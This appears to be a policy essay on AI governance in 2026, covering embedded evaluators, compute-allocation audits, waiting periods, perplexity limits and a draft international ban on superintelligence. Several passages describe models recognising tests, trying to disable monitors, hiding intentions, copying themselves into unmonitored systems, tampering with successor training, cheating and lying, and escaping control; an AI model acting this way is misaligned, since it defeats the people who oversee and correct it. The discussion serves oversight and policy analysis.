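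Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to embedded evaluators. At Anthropic, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the internal risk teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those with the least access need the company's approval to publish.

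In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, which its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a defined task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their own oversight. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

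Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised access at an employee's level, and these terms fall short of it. Critics quoted in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* object that no assessor can read the company's internal messages, and that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with staff not on an approved list. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, welcomes the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) but concludes that the pledge remains unmet. He seems right on both points. The other signatories of the accord have promised an external auditor, but that auditor need not have an employee's access.

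### Auditors who depend on the company

An auditor who needs the company's money or goodwill may soften a finding to keep the contract. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation work while conceding that pooled or government funding would be better. The two companies also run a joint business group. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that nobody should evaluate a lab while doing other significant business with it. Accenture would apparently fail that test. The independence rule in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes a ban on holding equity in the company, which is easier to satisfy than the letter's standard.

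METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies give it access and free use of their models. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. This is good evidence that an evaluator can receive access from a company and still criticise it publicly, but METR is a non-profit with a reputation to protect, so this may not apply to a consultancy.

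Redaction is harder to fix. When a company redacts parts of an evaluation, as Anthropic did with METR's acceleration assessment, readers have to trust the evaluator, much as they previously had to trust the company.

In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) draw on their experience as members of the body that reviews Meta's decisions about online content. They want overseers whose decisions bind the company, who choose their own members, and who keep their funding after an unpopular decision. No embedded evaluator has the power to bind a company. A levy on all frontier developers, distributed by an outside body that also assigns the auditors, would largely solve the problems of funding and selection, though opponents would still suspect large companies of shaping the rules against smaller rivals.

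### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test. It might refuse a harmful request that it would otherwise carry out, or hide an ability. More tests of the same kind would not help, because the model could recognise those too. Apollo Research found in earlier joint work with OpenAI that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour.

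Embedded evaluators can gather evidence outside of tests. At OpenAI, Apollo plans to look for training tasks that reward subversion and for attempts at subversion during real internal use. Logs of a model trying to disable a monitor would show that it attempts subversion, even if it had passed every test. Logs are less useful if the model hides its intentions well, so Apollo will also check whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts.

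This should lower the share of dangerous models that go unnoticed, but nobody yet knows by how much. It is also slow. Recent estimates suggest that the length of task models can complete doubles about every four months. If that continues, it will double during Apollo's pilot.

### Danger before release

Most of the duties that outsiders can see begin only when a model is released, after months of internal use. Apollo warns that during those months a misaligned model could copy itself into an unmonitored part of the company's systems or tamper with its successor's training. In early 2026, Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* that American policy on automated AI research rested mostly on faith in the companies. He nonetheless opposed binding standards at that point because he doubted that policymakers could write good ones.

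Some duties already apply before a model is released. Under SB 53, large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes confidential quarterly reports to the federal government on how far AI research has been automated, with any material change reported within four business days. The short deadline matters because, at a four-month doubling time, task length grows by about 68% (a factor of $2^{3/4}$) between one quarterly report and the next. A proposal published by Carnegie Endowment (2025) would regulate large developers as companies rather than one model at a time, so that duties could begin before there is a product.

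Reporting requirements alone do not stop a company from doing what it reports. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published in the law journal Just Security, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that both the development and the deployment of frontier AI can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify, report and independently audit. For example, if a rule barred a company from running any new model internally without monitoring, an auditor could compare the records of chip use with the monitoring logs and look for hours that appear in only one of them. This check would work on an unreleased model and, provided the model cannot alter the logs, would not require it to behave honestly in a test.

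The main difficulty is choosing constraints that are both checkable and important. An auditor can confirm that a monitor was running, but whether it would have noticed subtle sabotage is still an open research question. If the auditor finds a breach, somebody also needs the legal power to halt the work that day. Neither the accord nor the agreements with embedded evaluators provide that power.

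## The case for slowing capability research

Pacing means deliberately delaying the date at which developers reach a given level of AI capability, without ending development. Its supporters believe that unrestrained progress will leave evaluators too little time to inspect models and researchers too little time to learn how to make them safe. Pacing might require a company to hold back even if none of its models had failed a test, whereas supervision alone would let it build as fast as it could pass the checks.

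### From an open letter to a legislative plan

In July 2026, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The letter did not ask for a slowdown itself. thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Daniel Eth, who writes about AI safety, explaining the wording. He compares pausing to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not strapping a rocket engine to a car already going 65 miles an hour, at least until someone can switch the engine off. Another commenter had no idea how to pace development or measure its speed, and most proposals since July have tried to solve those two problems.

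Two developments persuaded Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, that it was time to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He also saw the Hugging Face attack as a warning about the whole industry. He feared that a swarm of agents as misaligned as those in the attack, but more capable, might take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months by hijacking computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He offered this as a worry, and it is better read as one than as a forecast.

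Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show the failures that matter, so researchers can now study them. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists what he would use the time for: alignment, testing, better-run operations, and interpretability (the science of what happens inside a model). Others dispute that a year of delay would lower the risk that much.

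Amodei's September plan had three steps: embedded evaluators in every frontier company, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. It said little about what a law would contain. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, partly addressed this with five principles for legislation.

The first three principles are a stricter form of supervised development. A company would assess the risks before it trains a frontier model or uses it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed private testers would then examine the model for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. They would also attack the company's defences to test whether its model parameters and algorithmic secrets could be stolen. Evaluators with employee-like access would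 monitor the company from inside. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), the government could block training and internal use as well as commercial release, subject to a defined procedure. This would provide the legal power that the White House Accord lacks.

The other two principles concern speed. One would limit recursive self-improvement by imposing a waiting period, and the other would require companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further. Amodei also wants existing liability to continue, so that a company could not escape a lawsuit merely by showing that it had complied with the AI law.

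thezvi supports the principles but doubts that they have enough teeth. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and keeps another as its real policy, and he expects less careful companies to find a mandatory risk report easy to game. He also presses Amodei on a promise. Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes that AI can be built safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. But he does not explain how the company would find out that it was wrong. This is a serious omission, since the case for pacing over a ban depends on that belief.

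### Waiting periods

A waiting period begins when a new model finishes training. During this period, the company may test the model and use it for safety and security work, but not for research that would make future models more capable. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period for every model that advances the frontier. Amodei suggests that the law require 60 to 90 days, and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that a qualified agency could extend the period. Amodei compares the measure to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running away.

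Some arithmetic shows why the comparison fits. Let $T$ be the number of days that one generation of models needs to produce the next, and $w$ the waiting period. If capability research stopped completely during the wait, a company could produce at most

$$\frac{365}{T+w}$$

generations a year. For $T = 120$, a 14-day wait lengthens each cycle by 12% and a 90-day wait by 75%. Now suppose that automation shortens $T$ to 20 days. Without a wait there would be about 18 generations a year. With a 14-day wait there would be about 11, and with a 90-day wait only three. However short $T$ becomes, a 90-day wait allows no more than about four generations a year, while a 14-day wait would still allow 26. So the longer period matters most in the situation that frightens people most, and Anthropic's own period would do rather little even then.

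The effect would be smaller than these figures, because the previous model and the human staff would keep working during the wait. A company could also make each generation a bigger step, or upgrade a model in many small increments and argue that none of them counts as a new frontier model. A law would have to define what starts the waiting period.

In the summer, AI Futures Project suggested a much longer lag, under which companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. The public would usually get a model before its developer could use it for research, so outsiders would see what it could do while there was still time to react. The rule would also delay the point at which an AI is capable of sabotaging research or aligning its successor to itself. People who doubt that recursive self-improvement will be fast have less reason to object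 than one might expect, since on their view an older model would do the research nearly as well.

The obvious way to cheat on a waiting period is to run the new model where auditors cannot see it. According to *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), an auditor would have to establish that no internal job uses the restricted model, that the company is not obtaining the same research through an outside customer or from a competitor's model, and that all of the company's chips are accounted for. Enforcing a waiting period therefore requires knowing how the company uses its compute, even though the rule does not mention compute.

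### Verified compute allocation disclosure

Lifland and his colleagues therefore want companies to start with verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD), an audited statement of how a company divides its compute among research, customers and other uses. In November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) set out a procedure for this disclosure and proposed capping the share of compute used for capability research.

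The company first logs every job on its chips. The log entry for a research job records the job's owner, the type of chip, the time, and the code and data. If the job runs a finished model, the entry records how much text the model processed and whether any output will be used for training. Entries also link to one another, so an auditor can trace an experiment back to the AI agent that started it.

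Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs. Larsen and Dean count a job as capability work if it increases capability at all, even if it also helps safety. Capability work therefore covers experimenting with algorithms, preparing training data, training models, and using internal models to support any of these. They concede that they cannot give a crisp definition and that there are many edge cases.

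An hour on a new chip is worth more than an hour on an old one, so the company converts all hours to a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100. If job $i$ ran for $h_i$ hours on chips with weight $w_i$, and $C$ is the set of capability jobs, the capability share is

$$s = \frac{\sum_{i \in C} w_i h_i}{\sum_{i} w_i h_i},$$

where the sum in the denominator also includes idle chips. The weights prevent an easy trick. Suppose a company puts its research on chips that are three times as fast as those serving its customers, and runs both for the same number of hours. By raw hours the research share is 50%, but by weighted hours it is 75%.

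The company then publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, together with an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. Larsen and Dean would also have it describe about 30 projects that it has classified as non-capability work, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they use. If a fraction $f$ of that compute is really capability work, the chance that at least one such project appears in the sample is

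$$1-(1-f)^{30}.$$

This is 96% for $f = 10\%$ but only 45% for $f = 2\%$, so a single report would catch large-scale mislabelling but often miss small amounts. Repeated reports would make detection more likely, provided the descriptions are honest enough for a reader to recognise the problem.

Finally, an independent auditor checks the disclosure. Larsen and Dean say their basic method could not verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong incentive to cheat. They worry most about compute left out of the company's declared stock and capability work given another label, since a company can drift into either without anyone telling an outright lie. They argue that with additional safeguards, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even under significant pressure. If that means 6% of total compute, a company that reports using 15% for capability research could really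 be using 21%, two fifths more than it admits. An error of that size may be tolerable for a domestic rule, but the 6% figure is Larsen and Dean's own estimate, and no company has yet gone through such an audit.

They want companies to publish the figures in documents where a false statement has consequences, first the safety framework that SB 53 requires and later financial disclosures. A chief executive who could be liable for the figures would probably have them checked carefully inside the company before publication.

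### How much time a cap would buy

In Larsen and Dean's example, an unrestrained company uses 66% of its compute for capability work and 19% to serve customers. Under the proposed shift, capability work falls to 20%, serving customers rises to 51%, and misuse monitoring and other research each rise to 11%. The company keeps earning money from its chips, which makes the proposal much easier to accept than a pause that leaves them idle.

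AI Futures Project roughly estimates that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion, the runaway growth in capability that could follow once AI automates AI research, by about a year. In an earlier exercise to estimate such effects, the group assumed that once AI could do all software engineering, companies would have to spend 70% of their compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research that they publish. This left 5% for capability research, and the group added another 5% to account for safety findings that also improve capability. It then ran its forecasting model with and without the rule, using the median assumptions of two of its forecasters.

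Such a model can compare policies, but its predicted dates need wide error margins because it mispredicted this year's acceleration. Larsen and Dean are not very confident in any detail of the proposal, which they published quickly because they considered the matter urgent.

A constant percentage also becomes weaker as a company buys more chips. Going from 66% to 15% cuts capability compute by a factor of 4.4. If the company's total compute doubled every year, an assumption chosen for simplicity, capability compute would return to its old level after

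$$\log_2 4.4 \approx 2.1$$

years. AI Futures Project admits a related weakness. A constant cap gains most of its time while models are still fairly weak, whereas time is worth most later on, when the danger is greater and researchers have better models to study and to help them.

For this reason the group would ultimately prefer a limit on risk. Several outside assessors would estimate the chance that a company's operations in the coming period lead to an irreversible catastrophe, and the company would have to stay below, say, 1% a month. It could then choose the cheapest way to comply, for example by using a less efficient but safer design. Three companies at that limit for a year would together run a risk of

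$$1-0.99^{36} \approx 30\%,$$

if the risks are independent. The group calls its threshold enormously high by the standards of aviation and still doubts that companies could easily meet it. Assessments of this kind leave a great deal to judgement, so companies would lobby the assessors and a hostile government could use them against a company it disliked. A compute cap is cruder, but it treats all frontier companies alike.

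A cap on research compute has a clear advantage over a delay that applies only to training runs, because it slows the improvement of algorithms. Under a delay alone, researchers can keep improving their algorithms while they wait for permission to train, building up what Lifland calls a software overhang. When the run begins, all these improvements go into it at once and progress jumps. Spies could also steal the improvements before then.

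Larsen and Dean think a year's delay would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the year to arrange something more durable, such as the international plan in their group's *AI 2040* or the agreement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted. By their account, the cap is therefore useful only if governments act during that year.

### Limits on capability

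OpenAI's leaders would limit what a model can do rather than the compute or time that goes into it. In *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on 30 November, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose a limit on how intelligent superintelligence may become relative to people. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. The limit would rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards at each threshold, and at the first they would have to show that people can still monitor the model.

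A limit of this kind needs a measure that works for every company. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested one eight days earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The first and longest phase of training, called pretraining, teaches a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. To measure how well it has learned this, researchers give it text that they kept out of the training data. If the model assigned probability $p_i$ to the token that actually came next at position $i$, then over $N$ tokens

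$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}.$$

OpenAI reports the log-perplexity $L$, where a lower value means better prediction. The quantity $e^{-L}$ is easier to picture, since it is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct tokens.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with this level |
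|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent OpenAI model | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| Expected next window | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

The probabilities depend on the assumption that OpenAI used natural logarithms. The step from 0.76 to the next window is about as large as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities in that window but does not know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before anyone crosses it, such as finding a replacement for today's chain-of-thought monitoring.

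He chose this measure because the danger may not depend on how much of the research AI does. After the upgrade to the 0.76 model, mathematical results that specialists had long wanted came out one after another. He thinks the same could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027, with people still in charge of the process. A limit on perplexity would cover that case, while a rule against full recursive self-improvement would not.

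Pachocki admits that perplexity has several defects as a measure. Companies train on different data and use different test texts, so their perplexity figures are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond directly to any task that people care about. Because some text is inherently unpredictable, nobody knows the lowest possible value, and near that value a tiny improvement may mean a large gain in ability. Perplexity also misses gains made outside pretraining, including those from chain-of-thought reasoning, which makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity.

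That last defect is probably the worst. thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores despite being almost three years apart, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from later stages of training. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's score would have missed most of that progress. If such a limit began to constrain companies, they would also have a strong reason to shift their effort to the stages it does not measure. Perplexity could serve as one trigger among several, as Altman and Brockman now describe it, but it would not work as the only one.

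Comparing results between companies is a smaller problem. Microsoft obtained OpenAI's permission to use the same test set and reported 0.819 for its model MAI-2 Base. The two companies' results are directly comparable because both split text into tokens in the same way. For other companies, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests measuring bits per byte, which divides the total prediction error by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens. But OpenAI's test set is its own internal code, so outsiders cannot check the published figures. A shared standard would need a text that a neutral body keeps secret from all developers.

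Altman calls the limit a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should lie, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. OpenAI relies on an agreement between companies, while Amodei wants a law.

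### What the companies have done so far

OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. Altman and Brockman say this pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. On 28 September it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns that its researchers had raised, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

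Anthropic has postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says the delay is meant to better protect the new model's parameters against theft and to improve its alignment. He says that no incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

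Mathur describes how Anthropic is using the delay in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and is now moving more than 100 others, including some of its senior technical leaders. It has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Moving capability researchers to other work should also reduce the software overhang that changing the date alone would create.

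Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose about half of it. The delay looks smaller relative to the pace of the technology. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about 27% in six weeks.

### Promises that bind nobody

In *Same Song, New Ticker*, the developer who writes the blog Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay took place, since no outsider saw the original date or will see the day training starts. The 14-day rule has the same weakness, and Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as exempt safety research. Meanwhile the company kept selling new products, releasing Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

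Anthropic had also already disclosed the delay to investors in its prospectus of 26 October, which listed a postponement of more than a month among the risks to the business. Tech Trenches rightly concedes that this is a reason to believe the schedule really changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But thezvi found that the same prospectus also states that Amodei's call for pacing "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", which makes clear to investors that his essays do not bind the company.

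Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the announcement. The rise is weak evidence that the delay cost the company nothing, because a major index provider was adding the stock to its indexes that same day, and funds that follow those indexes had to buy it.

Rivals do not have to wait when one company slows down. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, while Anthropic was postponing its next training run. Altman and Brockman complain that they keep making major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. They might learn this from an audited compute disclosure, but not from a promise that nobody can check.

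Companies may still copy each other's voluntary steps. Amodei relies on what he calls a race to the top. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. Two examples offer some support. OpenAI matched Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, and Microsoft published its perplexity figure soon after OpenAI did. But both companies gave up far less than they would by holding back a model, so these examples are weak evidence that companies would copy a long delay.

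Critics on the other side fear the rules will bind the wrong people. Hot Air argues that the kind of regulation Amodei proposes would depend on evaluators and institutions with close personal and financial ties to Anthropic. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei says nothing about how to keep officials in check, and that incumbents with many lawyers would end up writing the rules. Both objections are reasons to prefer limits that leave little to anyone's discretion, such as a fixed waiting period, but neither shows that the present pace is safe.

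Amodei agrees that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Because legislation is slow, he wants companies to set standards together in the meantime, but some useful agreements between competitors would be legally difficult without government support. A company that sets up VCAD voluntarily would at least give legislators a tested procedure to write into law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes the response of Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, to the November essay: "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." The law he wants, a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders, would permanently ban superintelligent AI.

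## The case for an international ban on superintelligence

A ban on superintelligence makes more sense than a slowdown if no pace of development is safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue this in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, and Soares is its president. They believe that nobody knows how to make a system far beyond human ability safe, and that people could not correct a failure afterwards. If they are right, slowing development would only postpone the disaster.

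### The argument and its premises

The argument starts from the premise that developers can reach superintelligence with methods like today's. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) breaks the book's case into separate claims. It bases this premise on two others, that capability keeps growing with compute and data and that no barrier stops that growth short of superintelligence.

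The next premise is that developers cannot reliably give such a system the goals they want. Training sets a model's parameters automatically, and nobody can set them by hand to give it a particular goal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites failures on much easier problems. Users can still trick models into producing what their developers tried to prevent, and models still cheat on tasks and lie to users.

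Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone, either on purpose, for example to stop people from building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing something else. Finally, they think people would get only one try. Engineers normally learn from a failure and repair the system, but a superintelligence that had escaped control would stop them from repairing it. In their view, researchers cannot learn enough from weaker models to get it right the first time, because the hardest problems appear only at the level of capability where failure is fatal.

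MIRI's *The Problem* concludes that, with anything like current understanding, the expected outcome is extinction. The case for a ban needs much less confidence than that. Suppose someone gives each of the four premises a probability of 56%, assuming that the ones before it hold. The chance that all four are true is

$$0.56^4 \approx 0.10.$$

Scher and colleagues consider a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and report that many experts put the risk at around that level. A person can therefore seriously doubt every premise and still support a ban. But if each premise has only a 20% probability, the risk falls to 0.16%, and the downsides of a ban matter much more.

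*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) objects that nobody could prove the book's predictions wrong. This seems only partly right. Researchers can test on existing models whether training instils the intended goals, and the results so far are mixed at best. They cannot safely test whether people get only one try, because the decisive experiment would be the predicted catastrophe.

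Supporters of pacing think researchers can learn enough from weaker models. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures Project considers loss of control more likely than not if the race continues. Yet his "Plan A" lets capabilities keep growing, slowly enough that superintelligence arrives around 2040. Researchers would study each generation of models and gradually hand over alignment work to AI. Scher and colleagues reply that any AI capable enough to solve alignment may already be dangerous. The choice between pacing and a ban probably depends mainly on whether an AI can be both safe and capable enough to help, and nobody has good evidence about that yet.

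### From relinquishment to a bill in Congress

The demand for a ban is older than today's AI. In 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, called in the magazine *Wired* for "relinquishment" of technologies he considered too dangerous, including intelligent robots. He wanted people to give up not only the machines but also the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He knew somebody would have to verify compliance, and he relied partly on scientists to refuse such work and report violations.

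The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Tens of thousands of people have signed it. As *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) explains, the prohibition would be lifted only with broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and with strong public support. The statement does not specify who would decide that a consensus exists. In the institute's polling, 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll found opinion leaning in the same direction. These respondents were agreeing with a principle and did not have to give anything up to do so.

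Sanders's office announced the most far-reaching American proposal on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place. The agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* proposes up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

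The definition in Sanders and Casar's bill is surprisingly broad, covering any AI that matches human performance across a wide range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. A court might well find that some existing models already qualify. Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) that it was unclear how much support the bill would get. An American law would not be enough by itself. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The bill would therefore commit the United States to seeking international agreements.

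### How the draft agreement would work

MIRI's researchers have written such an agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Its main limits are as follows.

| Activity | Limit | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Up to $10^{22}$ FLOP | No permission needed |
| Training a new model | $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP | The developer submits its code and data in advance, uses only approved methods, and needs written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
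| Training a new model | Above $10^{24}$ FLOP | Prohibited, apart from authorised exceptions such as medical technology |
| Further training of models older than the agreement | Above $10^{23}$ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Owning a cluster of AI chips | Above the capacity of 16 Nvidia H100s | The state moves it to a monitored facility and registers it within 120 days, then updates the register at least every 90 days |

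The ban would start at a tenth of the compute threshold for the EU's stricter duties. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in mid-2025, took about three times the permitted amount. People could keep using existing models.

The limit on clusters supports the limits on training. Sixteen H100s, which cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025, perform at most about $1.6 \times 10^{16}$ operations per second. To reach the level at which inspectors must approve a run, they would need

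$$\frac{10^{22}}{1.6 \times 10^{16}} \approx 6.3 \times 10^{5}\ \text{seconds},$$

or about a week. A prohibited run would take a hundred times as long, roughly two years at full theoretical speed. A cheat could link several small clusters, so the draft forbids that too and restricts research into training across scattered chips.

Restricting research is the most controversial part of the draft. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a run of $10^{22}$ FLOP, which needs no permission, would achieve what takes $10^{24}$ FLOP today. The draft would therefore ban or supervise work on more capable general-purpose AI and more efficient AI chips, while allowing narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars.

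In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) mentions prison sentences as a plausible penalty and guesses that research effort would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, a cut to 10% would stretch those four years to about forty-two. Scher calls the estimate speculative. It may also be too optimistic, because AI systems may soon do much of the research, and they are easier to copy and harder to find than human researchers.

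An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A technical body would coordinate inspections and update the limits, and both countries would also check each other with their own intelligence services. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, a state accused of a breach has five days to answer an inquiry. If the council confirms a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up chips or call for sanctions. If there is credible evidence that somebody is trying to build superintelligence, members may restrict trade, appeal to the UN Security Council and, as a last resort, attack the facility by cyber or military means. Because the council needs consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself, so enforcement between them would depend on what each was prepared to do alone.

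The ban has no fixed end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that states might lift it once alignment researchers have a record of success over several years, experts agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse exist. Development would then resume in a single project under global monitoring.

A proposal for a shorter halt is called "Plan S". In one version, states stop capability research for at least three to five years and then resume it more slowly than under Plan A, with the stated aim of eventually building superintelligence. MIRI's draft sets no such timetable, and its halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues grant that five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they still want an agreement that permits a long halt, because leaders could shorten it if alignment proved easier than expected.

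Some who prefer Plan A object that a shutdown would probably collapse eventually. MIRI's draft is vulnerable to this objection because it leaves existing chips in place, so a state that defected could quickly start a large training run. If states dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose the milder version to preserve the safe use of existing models.

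### Whether a ban is feasible

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not exist. Shortly after the Statement on Superintelligence appeared, Alibaba's chief executive announced a plan to invest more than $53 billion in pursuing superintelligence. The American Enterprise Institute took this as evidence that rivals would keep racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses game theory to challenge the assumption that stopping is against a state's interest, though real governments may still believe that it is.

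Time may be a bigger obstacle than interests. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before they signed the START nuclear treaty in 1991, whereas some forecasters expect AI to surpass the best human researchers in 2027. The draft's own numbers are ageing as well. Its authors set the limit with the algorithms of August 2025 in mind. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since then, by December 2026 a legal run of $10^{24}$ FLOP achieves what took

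$$10^{24} \times 3^{16/12} \approx 4.3 \times 10^{24}$$

FLOP in August 2025, more than DeepSeek-V3 used. The technical body could lower the limit, but each reduction would bring more ordinary hardware under the controls.

MIRI argues that a ban becomes harder the longer governments wait. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines a regime based on the MIRI draft, explains that once catastrophically dangerous systems exist, governments would have to monitor how models are run as well as how they are trained, which would require much more intrusive inspection.

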